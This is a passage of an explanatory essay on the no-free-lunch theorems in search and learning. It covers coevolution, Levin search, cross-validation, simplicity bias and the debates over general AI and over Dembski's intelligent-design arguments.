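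It therefore makes sense to choose move 2. Over all 16 functions, a rule that picks the move with the better training result has an average worst case of 11/16, against 9/16 for a rule that picks the move with the poorer result. If both rules break ties in the same way, the first rule does better on four functions and worse on none. The original theorem doesn't apply because it requires performance to depend only on the scores found during the search, and the champion's result depends partly on a reply that was never tried in training.

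The choice of training games matters too. Suppose each move has ten possible replies, payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is time for ten games. Without training, the average worst case is 1/11, or about 0.091. By Wolpert and Macready's formulas, trying one reply to each of ten moves raises it only to 0.100. Trying all ten replies to a single move, and switching to another move if the results are poor, raises it to 0.123. These gains are modest but require no assumption about which payoff functions are likely. They also don't depend entirely on a perfect opponent. In the two-move example, move 2 keeps the same average lead of 1/4 even if the opponent knows only a quarter of the payoffs. Service and Tauritz's *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* later added another case of a free lunch in coevolution.

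Wolpert and Macready exclude biological coevolution from this result. In their model of it, species or genes have strategies, and a function f turns the current strategies and population frequencies into new frequencies. Biological evolution doesn't produce a champion for a final contest, so performance depends only on the frequencies that actually occur. If no combination of strategies and frequencies recurs, which they consider a reasonable approximation, the original theorem applies. Any two sets of rules for choosing strategies then perform equally well on average over all f. But because that average includes every conceivable f, even those under which better camouflage makes an animal rarer, it doesn't show how well a given set of rules performs under the f that holds on Earth.

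### Continuous search spaces

A dispute over continuous search spaces is about which functions to include in the average. Auger and Teytaud argued in *Continuous Lunches Are Free!* (2007) that no-free-lunch theorems typically fail when the candidates form a continuum, such as all the real numbers from 0 to 1. Vose called this a common misconception in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (2015). Vose, Rowe and Wright had already proved that the theorem holds for search spaces of any kind, again for sets closed under permutation.

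The two results are compatible because Auger and Teytaud consider only measurable functions. Roughly, a function is measurable if the candidates that score above any given level have a definite total length. Shuffling the continuum can destroy this property by scattering the points of an interval into a set with no definite length. Vose proved that if a closed set contains only measurable functions, each function gives the same score to almost every candidate. Requiring measurability therefore excludes all but these trivial closed sets, and Vose regards the requirement as artificial.

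*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* gives an example of a tie between search algorithms without measurability, in which the score of every point is an independent random draw. If the draws come from a normal distribution, almost every resulting function has no lower bound, so it has no minimum to find. The paper accepts Auger and Teytaud's theorem but reports a gap in their proof, where they confuse the randomness of the function with the randomness of the algorithm. This dispute matters little for a search through computer programs, because the search space is finite.

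### Levin's universal search

Apart from self-play, the exceptions so far depend on which problems are likely. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that avoids the theorem differently, because it has access to the problem itself. It works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, where a single multiplication shows whether an answer is right.

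Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and gives more time to the shorter ones. A program of l bits gets about 1/2ˡ of the time. The search can do this in rounds. In round i, it runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning, allows a program of l bits 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, and checks any output. If the programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, the round takes at most 2ⁱ steps.

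Suppose some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first round that allows it at least t steps, and by the end of that round the search has used fewer than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps in total. The factor 4 × 2ˡ depends on the program's length but not on the problem's size. If a fast method of factoring exists, Levin's search is therefore just as fast up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that method. In this limited sense, Levin's search is a universally good search, which Bartlett said could not exist.

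Levin's search doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorem covers only black-box search. A black-box search for a factor of 91 tries numbers and gets back only whether each one is right, whereas Levin's programs receive the number 91 and can calculate with it. Levin also measures effort in computing steps, while the theorem counts the candidates scored.

The constant factor makes the method impractical. A program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, gets one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the computing time. Even if it needed only a microsecond on its own, it would take about 40 quadrillion years to finish. Shortening the program by one bit halves the wait, so the choice of programming language matters a great deal. Someone who already knew how to solve the problem could choose a language in which the right program is only a few bits long, but the search would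 then succeed because of that person's knowledge. Levin's search also needs a quick and reliable check of each answer, and nobody has such a check for general intelligence.

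## No free lunch in learning, and whether a general learner is possible

A no-free-lunch argument looks more promising against a general learner, which has to cope with many different tasks, than against the search that finds it. The relevant theorems are about supervised learning, in which a program gets a training set of inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of other inputs. The computer scientist Cullen Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996) proved that all learners predict the labels of inputs outside the training set equally well on average, if every possible labelling counts equally. With two possible labels, every learner is right half the time on average.

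### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds. Suppose someone has tried five kinds and found the two hot ones tasty and the three cold ones not. One cold kind and two hot kinds remain, and each could be tasty or not, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible combinations.

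The obvious prediction is that hot oatmeal is tasty (T) and cold oatmeal is not (N). A contrary learner predicts the opposite for every kind it has not tried.

| True labels of the untried kinds (cold, hot, hot) | Correct predictions, obvious learner (N, T, T) | Correct predictions, contrary learner (T, N, N) |
|---|---|---|
| N, N, N | 1 | 2 |
| N, N, T | 2 | 1 |
| N, T, N | 2 | 1 |
| N, T, T | 3 | 0 |
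| T, N, N | 0 | 3 |
| T, N, T | 1 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 1 | 2 |
| T, T, T | 2 | 1 |

Each learner gets 12 predictions right over the eight rows, an average of 1.5 out of three. Any other learner would average the same, because each untried kind is tasty in four rows and not tasty in the other four. Any guess about it is therefore right in half the rows, whatever the five known labels were.

Both learners agree with everything the taster knows. They differ in their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. When all labellings count equally, no bias is better than any other.

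The theorem counts errors only on unseen inputs, since a learner can get the others right by memorizing them. The theorem also depends on how mistakes are penalized, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out. Suppose a learner outputs the probability that a bowl is tasty, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the true label, which is 1 for tasty and 0 for not. A learner that always outputs 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4 every time, while one that always outputs 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 1/2 over all labellings. The first learner does better without any assumption about the world, even though it has learned nothing from the data.

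As in the theorem for search, the result depends mostly on the equal weights. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, objected in 1995 that equal weights describe "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". In such a universe, tasting five bowls gives no evidence about the sixth.

### No learner succeeds at everything

Another no-free-lunch theorem, from a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014), does not depend on how likely each labelling is. For every learner, there is some task that it fails and another learner solves. The argument runs roughly as follows, for inputs that are all equally likely to come up:

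1. The learner sees the labels of at most half of the possible inputs.
2. Averaged over all labellings, it gets half of the remaining inputs wrong, so it is wrong on at least a quarter of all inputs.
3. The error on at least one labelling must be as high as the average, so there is a labelling on which the learner is wrong at least a quarter of the time.
4. Another learner, which ignores its data and always gives that particular labelling as its answer, makes no mistakes on it.

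The proof averages over labellings only as an intermediate step, so the result holds even if real labellings are not equally likely. But the conclusion is modest, because the task on which the learner fails may be one that nobody will ever face, and the learner that solves it may have had the answer built in.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, collects similar results for learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. In an early result, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any predictor a computer can run will be wrong every time on some sequence, namely the one in which each bit is the opposite of what it predicts. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so a different machine can predict it perfectly. Putnam showed that this new machine can also learn everything the old one could, and concluded that there is no cleverest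 learning machine.

Belot also shows that success is rare among all possible sequences, if success means eventually making no more mistakes. After its last mistake, the predictor's own answers determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite beginning has only one continuation on which it makes no further mistakes. The finite beginnings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sequences on which the predictor succeeds can be too, but there are too many endless sequences to number this way.

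Even given these results, some learners are better than others. In Putnam's argument, the new machine is strictly better than the old one, and another machine is better still. A critic can use the argument to show that no computable learner is perfectly general, but it doesn't limit how general a learner can become.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

In practice, people choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation. The simplest version trains each algorithm on half of the data, measures its errors on the other half, and keeps the algorithm with the fewest. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the algorithm with the most errors. Both procedures are fixed rules for turning data into predictions, so both count as learners under the theorem, and they perform equally well when averaged over all labellings.

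Wolpert's example of two professors extends this to search. Smith and Jones each propose a search algorithm for every problem they are given, and Smith's algorithms have done better on most problems so far. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will start to win. Across all possible universes, the two observers do equally well, even if Jones always proposes random search. Past success is evidence of future success only given some assumption about the world. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps the learners that did well on earlier tasks needs such an assumption.

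Cross-validation nevertheless comes with a mathematical guarantee that anti-cross-validation lacks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove it for a version that trains on the first half of n examples and tests on the second. With m algorithms to choose from, the expected error of the chosen one exceeds that of the best one by at most

√(ln m / n)

With 10,000 examples, this is about 2.1 percentage points for 100 algorithms and only 3.7 for a million. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation comes within the same distance of the worst algorithm. The guarantee holds for every way of labelling the inputs, which seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem.

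The two results are consistent because the guarantee is relative to the algorithms being chosen among. Cross-validation finishes within 2.1 points of the best algorithm, and anti-cross-validation finishes within 2.1 points of the worst. So anti-cross-validation can do better on average only if the best and worst are less than about 4.3 points apart. When all labellings are weighted equally, the gap is usually this small, because almost every labelling is patternless and every algorithm is wrong about half the time. Cross-validation does better when the choice of algorithm makes a large difference.

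Wolpert does not accept guarantees like this as a reason to prefer one learner to another. They usually count errors on all inputs, including those in the training set, and he says that nobody can turn them into claims about unseen inputs without an assumption about which labellings are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the error on all inputs and the error on unseen inputs are often almost identical. If inputs have 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely and there are fewer than a million examples, the expected difference is less than about one in a million. For most practical purposes, they have the stronger argument here. But the guarantee does not imply that any of the algorithms is good, and showing that still requires an assumption about which labellings are likely.

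The guarantee also requires that all the examples, past and future, be independent draws from the same source. Smith's record is good evidence if the two keep getting problems from one source, but it may be worthless if that source might change tomorrow.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods are complete learners only once someone gives them a model, meaning a set of possible answers or a prior over them. For example, empirical risk minimization needs a set of possible rules, such as all decision trees of a certain size, from which it picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training set. With F rules and n training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln F / 2n). The method can therefore be justified relative to the set of rules, because someone with good reason to think that the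 set contains a useful rule also has good reason to use the method.

On this view, the theorems show that a learning method combined with a particular model has a bias and will fail on some tasks that the same method could handle with a different model. They do not show that all learning methods are equally unjustified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the model still needs to be justified. Evidence for it would rest on further assumptions, and those on others, which leads back to the problem of induction, David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what reason we have to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

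Wolpert applies his no-free-lunch results to scientists as well as algorithms, which weakens them as an objection to AI in particular. If one scientist produces better theories than another in some universes, the other does better in the rest, and they may be unable to tell from their data which kind of universe they are in. Someone who trusts human science despite these results needs a separate reason to distrust machine learning.

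Sterkenburg and Grünwald usually think of a human user as supplying the model. The mathematics is the same if an earlier search supplies it, provided that the search did not use the examples that appear in the guarantee. They also warn that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning, where the training procedure itself favours some answers over others that fit the data equally well.

### Why a preference for simplicity helps a learner

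Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, is the best-known candidate for a very general bias. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned it into a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. His method produces probabilities, but a simplified version that predicts one bit at a time shows why it works:

1. Take all programs that output sequences of bits, and give a program of l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ. With a suitable way of encoding programs, the weights add up to at most 1.
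2. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote among the programs that have matched the sequence so far.
3. A wrong prediction means that programs with at least half of the remaining weight voted for the wrong bit. Remove them.
4. Suppose a program of K bits generates the actual sequence. It never votes wrongly, so its weight of 2⁻ᴷ always remains.
5. After K + 1 mistakes, the total remaining weight would be less than 2⁻ᴷ, which is impossible. The method therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

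If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes in all. This does not contradict Putnam, because no computer can carry out the method in full. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general procedure can identify them.

Simplicity helps much less in search than in learning, as the earlier results on needles in haystacks showed. A learner that predicts a bad score for every candidate is wrong about a needle function only at the needle, but a search has to find the needle.

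Wolpert was criticizing a 2013 paper by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which used this kind of mathematics, when he objected that such results assume a prior. The limit of K mistakes holds without assuming a prior, but it is useful only if K is small. For a patternless sequence, K is about as large as the number of bits, so the method may be wrong as often as guessing by coin toss. Occam's razor therefore works only if the patterns we meet have short descriptions.

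### Are real data simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for evidence that they do. They first proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, based on compression. Someone sending a list of labels to a receiver who already has the inputs can send a program that predicts the labels, followed by any corrections. If the predictions are good, there is little to correct, so the message is shorter than the plain list. But at most one random list in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits.

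It follows that on random labels, whatever the predictions save, the length of the program almost always cancels. If there are n labels from C classes and the program's Kolmogorov complexity is K, then with high probability the average cost of the corrections, in bits per label, is at least

log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + small terms) / n

For a million yes-or-no labels, random guessing has a loss of one bit per label. A program of 10,000 bits can reduce that loss by only about 1%. The bound also applies to the training data, so a program much shorter than the list of labels cannot fit those labels well, let alone predict new ones.

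Goldblum and colleagues tested real labels by training neural networks on tables of data from various fields and on two standard collections of small photographs. They then added up the bits needed for the compressed network, the corrections and the code. For most of the tables and both photo collections, the total was far below the length of the plain list of labels. The chance of saving even 1,000 bits on random labels is at most one in 2⁹⁹⁹, so the labels in those datasets almost certainly did not come from the uniform distribution.

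That is strong evidence against equal weights for the datasets they used, but weaker evidence about problems in general, because people tend to collect and publish data they expect to be useful for prediction.

A second experiment tested whether a learner designed for one field could work in others. Convolutional networks are built for pictures, where neighbouring pixels tend to be related. Goldblum and colleagues applied them to tables instead, including data on airline delays and on which items people click. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. The networks still predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels in these images had no special connection.

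To explain why, the researchers used a bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its n training examples. If the classifier compresses to K bits, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a classifier compresses to 1,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples, then with 99% probability its error rate on new examples will be at most 5.9 percentage points higher than on the training examples. For the networks trained on tables, the bounds were close to the measured errors. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a bias toward simple answers accounts for almost all of the networks' success on these tables.

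They found the same preference in language models. They tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the length of its shortest formula increased. The largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smaller ones.

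GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, before training, with its parameters set at random. They had it generate sequences of ten binary symbols and measured complexity by the length of the shortest repeating pattern, which captures only a narrow kind of simplicity. Simple sequences were again exponentially more likely, and training strengthened the preference. Since the untrained model had seen no data, its bias must have come from the network's architecture and the way its parameters were drawn, both of which people had chosen.

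### Choosing a learner automatically

Critics often use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a person has to select the right learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues tested this claim by calculating what happens when a computer tries 100 million models on 20,000 examples set aside for the purpose and keeps the best one. They report a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new examples will exceed its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points, though their formula gives about 2.4. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so a computer can choose among very many models with little risk of picking one that did well only by chance.

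They also point out that 280 characters of code can specify an image classifier close to the best of its time. Even choosing among all programs that short would take only tens of thousands of examples.

But this calculation leaves out the work of finding the program. A text of 280 characters takes roughly 2,000 bits, so there are up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to test one by one. A modest amount of data can show that a program is good once a search has found it. But the search needs intermediate programs that lead it there, and a good bound on learning does not guarantee that they exist.

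A single learner can sometimes do well in situations that would otherwise call for different learners. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network, does well on small collections of photographs and poorly on large ones, while a larger network called ViT does the reverse. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. The combination did well on both kinds of collection because it used the larger network only when there was enough data to justify it. People designed both networks and the penalty, so the result doesn't show that a search could have produced this learner unaided.

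### From the theorems to general intelligence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used no free lunch to argue against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, which he has since updated on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. The essay appeared during a wider dispute over whether an AI could improve itself in a runaway process. The same year, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

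Hoel bases his case on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering rather than on the theorem itself, which he recognizes covers all possible problems without regard to how likely they are. He argues that no organism could be hardier than a tardigrade, reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas, because adapting to one environment usually makes an organism less fit for others. He thinks that improving a brain or a network for some problems likewise makes it worse at others. As evidence, he cites a study by the AI researcher Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. Hoel expects that specialists would outcompete a generalist even if one existed.

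The principle is not a theorem, so it depends on evidence, and some of that evidence has changed. In his update, Hoel acknowledges that single systems now do well at many tasks. He expects AI to match humans in general ability within his lifetime but still considers true superintelligence impossible. Tests by Goldblum and colleagues also count against a strict trade-off, since a network design made for images worked on tabular data too.

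Trade-offs exist because any physical system has limited memory, time and energy. A commenter on Hoel's essay accepted this but asked why the limits should fall near human ability. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and a machine can be very fast by human standards without approaching the speed of light. Hoel's organism has to win in every environment, which is a much higher standard than outperforming humans at the tasks humans handle.

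AISafety.info, a site that explains the risks of advanced AI, gives the most direct answer to the argument from the theorem. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to perform well only in our universe, whose laws provide a great deal of structure. It doesn't matter if it does badly in universes without that structure, so the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is impossible. The site also predicts that artificial systems will exploit the structure much more effectively than humans do. That prediction needs separate evidence, since a task can be possible in principle and still be beyond any search that people have the resources to run.

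Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that any claim of general intelligence is incomplete until it specifies a set of tasks, how likely each one is, how to measure success and what resources are available. His proof takes an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent counts as general if only the first task occurs, but not if only the second does. The proof is almost trivial, but it exposes a gap in many claims about AGI. Human intelligence is relative in the same way, and Majumdar notes that people fail at large-scale arithmetic that machines do easily.

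He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a general agent no longer general, but his proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate his definition allows. If an agent may fail on 5% of tasks, shifting 6% of the probability onto tasks it cannot do will disqualify it, but the proof does not show that a 1% shift would.

The usual definition of general intelligence loosely specifies a set of tasks, those that humans handle. The theorems rule out a learner that beats guessing when all labellings count equally, and a computable predictor that masters every computable sequence. Neither result rules out a learner that matches or exceeds humans on all the tasks they handle, provided those tasks have enough structure in common for one set of biases to suit them. Goldblum and colleagues found such structure in tables, photographs and short number sequences. Their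 experiments did not include long tasks such as running a business or planning a course of research, where feedback is slow and each decision changes the problem.

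## The theorem used against natural selection

William Dembski used the no-free-lunch theorem against natural selection years before Bartlett used it against AutoML-Zero. Dembski is a mathematician and philosopher and a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things must be the work of an intelligent agent. His book *No Free Lunch* (2002) is about what he calls specified complexity. Something has this property, roughly, if it is very improbable and fits a pattern that people can describe independently of it.

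The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström is one of Dembski's critics. Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, outlined the argument for a single species in a fixed environment. It runs roughly like this:

1. The search space is the set of all DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, about three billion letters. Only a minute fraction of them would produce a complex organism. Häggström puts it somewhere between one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and one in 10 to the power of a billion.
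2. Blind search would almost certainly never find such a sequence.
3. Averaged over all fitness functions, no search does better than blind search, and natural selection is no exception.
4. Natural selection can therefore succeed only if it happens to suit the actual fitness function.
5. That match needs an explanation too, and intelligence is the only known source of such things.

Dembski calls the difficulty behind the last step the displacement problem. He argues that if a helpful fitness function explains the organisms, the specified complexity has only moved from the organisms to the function. Häggström's 2005 preprint of the same title presents the argument as a dilemma: either fitness is as random as the theorem assumes and natural selection cannot work, or it is not and a designer must have arranged it.

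This argument is stronger than appealing to the theorem alone because it addresses the usual reply that real problems are not random. People who don't advocate intelligent design have also asked where the match comes from. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asked in 2000 where the "good" fitness landscapes came from, and Häggström thinks Dembski took the idea from him. In computer searches, a programmer often supplies the match.

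Dembski told critics in 2002 that displacement was his key point, that the theorems were only one instance of it, and that he had never meant to offer a strict mathematical proof. *Icons of ID* (2004), an article on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, argues that he played down the theorems only after others had pointed out flaws in how he applied them.

Wolpert (2002) reviewed the book himself in *William Dembski's treatment of the no free lunch theorems is written in jello* and found the argument too imprecise to call right or wrong. Dembski had never properly specified the quantities that the theorems connect, such as the search algorithm and the probability of each fitness function. Wolpert did not dismiss the project in principle. He wrote that if Dembski had shown that some search in nature beat all but one in 10⁵⁰ of the alternatives, biologists would have a major mystery to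 explain.

He also objected that species coevolve, so each one changes the fitness functions of the others. This objection is weaker, because three years later he and Macready excluded biological coevolution from their own free-lunch result, and Häggström thinks it is easy to devise a no-free-lunch theorem for coevolving species. Häggström also rejects a similar objection by the biologist Allen Orr about fitness that changes over time. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011), Holloway took replies of this kind as an admission that the theorem would defeat natural selection in a simpler model. Häggström's own reply avoids this criticism because it works for one species with fixed fitness.

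### What shuffled fitness would look like

When all fitness functions are equally likely, as the theorem assumes, knowing the fitness of one DNA sequence doesn't help predict the fitness of any other. Häggström compares searching for a fit sequence to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than another.

If fitness were shuffled among genomes, changing one letter in a healthy person's genome would produce a sequence no more likely to yield a living organism than a string of random letters. About nine billion sequences differ from a human genome by one substituted letter. Even at the most generous of Häggström's odds, one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected number of viable sequences among them would be about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰. He remarks that, given the human mutation rate, none of us would be alive.

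In reality, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Häggström calls this tendency clustering and sees it as a case of like causes having like effects. One reason for it is that most human DNA is non-coding, so most single-letter changes have no detectable effect. Another is that a change inside a gene usually alters one protein and leaves thousands of others unchanged, so the cell still does nearly everything it did before. Some single-letter changes are fatal, but they are exceptions.

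Assuming a uniform distribution over fitness functions makes clustering practically impossible from the start, and no amount of evidence can change that. A defender of Dembski might still call the average over all fitness functions fair because it includes the clustered ones. Häggström's preprint has a thought experiment that shows the problem. Suppose biologists measure a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences, with each pair far from all the others, and find that fitness is nearly the same within every pair but varies widely between pairs. Most scientists would conclude that neighbours tend to have similar fitness. Someone who assumed the uniform distribution could not, because under that assumption the measured pairs give no information about the rest.

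The other half of the dilemma, that any departure from randomness must come from a designer, makes sense only if undirected nature would produce uniformly random fitness. Häggström replies that nobody has proposed a physical mechanism that would do so, and that uniform distributions are rarely good models of what natural laws produce. This defeats the dilemma, but it doesn't show that evolution can reach any particular organism. Häggström says in a footnote that clustering alone does not guarantee a path up to high fitness peaks, and that anyone who claims there is no such path has to study realistic models of fitness.

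### Active information

Dembski later worked with Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, on a way to measure how much a search gains from its match with a problem. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare the probability q that a search succeeds with the probability p that a single blind guess succeeds. They call the difference, measured in bits, active information:

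I₊ = log₂(q/p)

Each bit means the chance of success has doubled. The full difficulty of the problem, −log₂ p, is called its endogenous information, and the difficulty that remains, −log₂ q, is called its exogenous information.

One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. A thief who tries eight of the 100,000 combinations succeeds with probability 0.00008, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If the thief is told that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain. The probability rises to 0.00256 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits, so the tip supplies 5 bits of active information. If the tip is wrong, a thief who follows it will never open the lock, and the active information is negative.

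The best-known example is a program in Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that evolves the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The phrase has 28 characters, each drawn from 26 letters and a space. There are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length, so the endogenous information is log₂(1.2 × 10⁴⁰), or about 133 bits.

Dembski and Marks analyse a search that redraws every wrong character at random in each round and keeps every correct one. A given character is still wrong after n rounds with probability (26/27)ⁿ, so the whole phrase is finished with probability

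q = (1 − (26/27)ⁿ)²⁸

The chance of success is about 52% after 100 rounds and 98.5% after 200. The active information after 200 rounds is therefore also about 133 bits. Blind guessing would account for fewer than 8 of these bits in 200 guesses. The other 125 or so come from feedback on which characters are right.

Dawkins's program made copies of a phrase with random errors and kept the copy closest to the target, without locking any characters in place. According to *Commentary on William A. Dembski's "No Free Lunch"*, Dembski invented two of the three steps he attributed to the program. This criticism does not affect the figure of 133 bits, because that figure applies to any search that almost always finds the phrase.

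A simpler search that Dembski and Marks analyse shows how feedback produces the match. It starts with 100 wrong bits, flips one at random, and keeps the change only if the score improves. When k bits are still wrong, a flip helps with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k flips on average. Summing over k from 1 to 100 gives 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 519 flips on average. The mutations are random throughout, but the string ends up matching the target because selection acts on the scores and the scoring rule contains the target.

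In Dawkins's example, a person wrote that rule and already knew the answer. Dembski and Marks are right that researchers can overlook such help. They ask anyone who reports a successful evolutionary search to state how hard the problem was for blind search and how much active information the search had. This request is reasonable, and it would help readers judge how much human design went into the search.

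But the measure compares two probabilities without identifying why they differ. Suppose a valley floor covers one-thousandth of the land and almost every stone dropped on the slopes rolls down to it. Compared with stones that land at random spots, these have about 10 bits of active information, all of it due to gravity and the shape of the ground. Erik (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, observed that Dembski's earlier terms, such as specified complexity, were also closely related to logarithms of probabilities.

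The number also depends on what counts as a blind guess. Dembski and Marks make all strings equally likely, though they allow other baselines. They follow Jacob Bernoulli's principle that events should get equal probabilities when there is no prior knowledge of them. They report that accounting for letter frequencies lowers the average information per character in English from 4.76 to 4.05 bits. If blind guesses follow these frequencies, a typical 28-character phrase has a difficulty of about 113 bits instead of 133. A search that always found the phrase would then have 20 fewer bits of active information, even though the search itself was the same.

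### The search for a search

The displacement argument also depends on the claim that a good search is hard to find. In 2005 Dembski e-mailed a draft on the subject to Wolpert, Dawkins and other critics, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005). Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, argued that good searches do not "magically materialize" and that some search process has to discover them. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, set out to prove that the search for a good search is at least as difficult as the original search.

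They represent a search by the probability with which it picks each candidate. Suppose there are three boxes and a prize in one of them. Blind search picks each box with probability 1/3, and a better search might pick the right one with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1 each. Now draw a search at random, with all possible sets of three probabilities equally likely. The limit on finding a good one follows in a few lines:

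1. The draw treats all boxes alike, so the average probability of picking the right one is 1/3, the same as for blind search. Call this p.
2. Suppose that a fraction r of all searches succeed with probability at least q. These searches alone contribute at least r × q to the average.
3. So r × q cannot be greater than p, and r cannot be greater than p/q.

Drawing a good search and then succeeding with it is therefore no more likely than succeeding with a blind guess. Finding a search with a given number of bits of active information requires at least that many bits.

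Dembski and Marks also prove a much stronger result. With K candidates and one target, the fraction of searches that succeed with probability at least q is (1 − q) to the power K − 1. With three boxes, a quarter of all searches find the prize at least half the time. For Dawkins's phrase, the fraction that succeed at least half the time is about one in 2 to the power 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, so guessing the phrase itself is far easier. (The claim fails for searches that are only slightly better than blind. With three boxes, 36% of searches find the prize with probability at least 0.4, and a blind guess succeeds only a third of the time.)

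The proof is sound, but it again assumes a uniform distribution, this time over searches instead of fitness functions. Wolpert similarly restored the tie between algorithms by averaging over every possible P(f). For 28-character strings, a search drawn uniformly is almost always close to blind. On average, even its most likely string is only about 93 times as likely as under blind guessing, a chance of less than one in 10³⁸. Good searches are rare here because of the uniform assumption, which also made clustering rare in the earlier case.

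Dembski and Marks's own examples show how much depends on this choice. In a grid of 16 squares with the target in the bottom right corner, they suppose that only two searches are possible, each with probability 1/2. One picks at random from the right-hand column and the other from the bottom three rows. The overall probability of finding the target is 1/6, compared with 1/16 for blind search, a gain of 1.4 bits. If the target is in the bottom left corner, the probability falls to 1/24, which is worse than blind search. The result depends on which searches can occur, how likely each one is, and whether they suit the target.

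In nature, physics and chemistry determine which processes occur. Natural selection happens wherever things copy themselves and pass on differences that affect how many copies they leave, so nothing had to pick it out of a collection of all conceivable searches. How the first things to copy themselves this way arose is an open scientific question, but a uniform draw over conceivable searches doesn't help answer it.

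### Whether only a mind can supply the match

Dembski has since developed these results into a general law. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he introduced a 2025 monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information", published in the intelligent-design journal BIO-Complexity. He defended the law in a four-part podcast interview, and Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) extends it to theories of how life arose.

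As Mind Matters (2025) summarizes the law, nothing can solve a hard problem unless it already has the necessary information or can get it. If this means that a successful search must match its problem, the law agrees with Wolpert and Macready, and a biologist can accept it. Natural selection can get information from the environment because organisms live, die and reproduce there, and their genomes come to reflect what worked. In a 2022 reply to the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, Dembski wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". That is a fair description if the environment counts as a source.

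Dembski's further claim that the ultimate source must be a mind does not follow from the mathematics. Häggström quotes him as writing in *No Free Lunch* that "all our evidence points to intelligence" as the only source of specified complexity. That evidence comes largely from things people designed. Living things are the disputed case, and to leave them out of the evidence is to assume that natural selection did not produce them.

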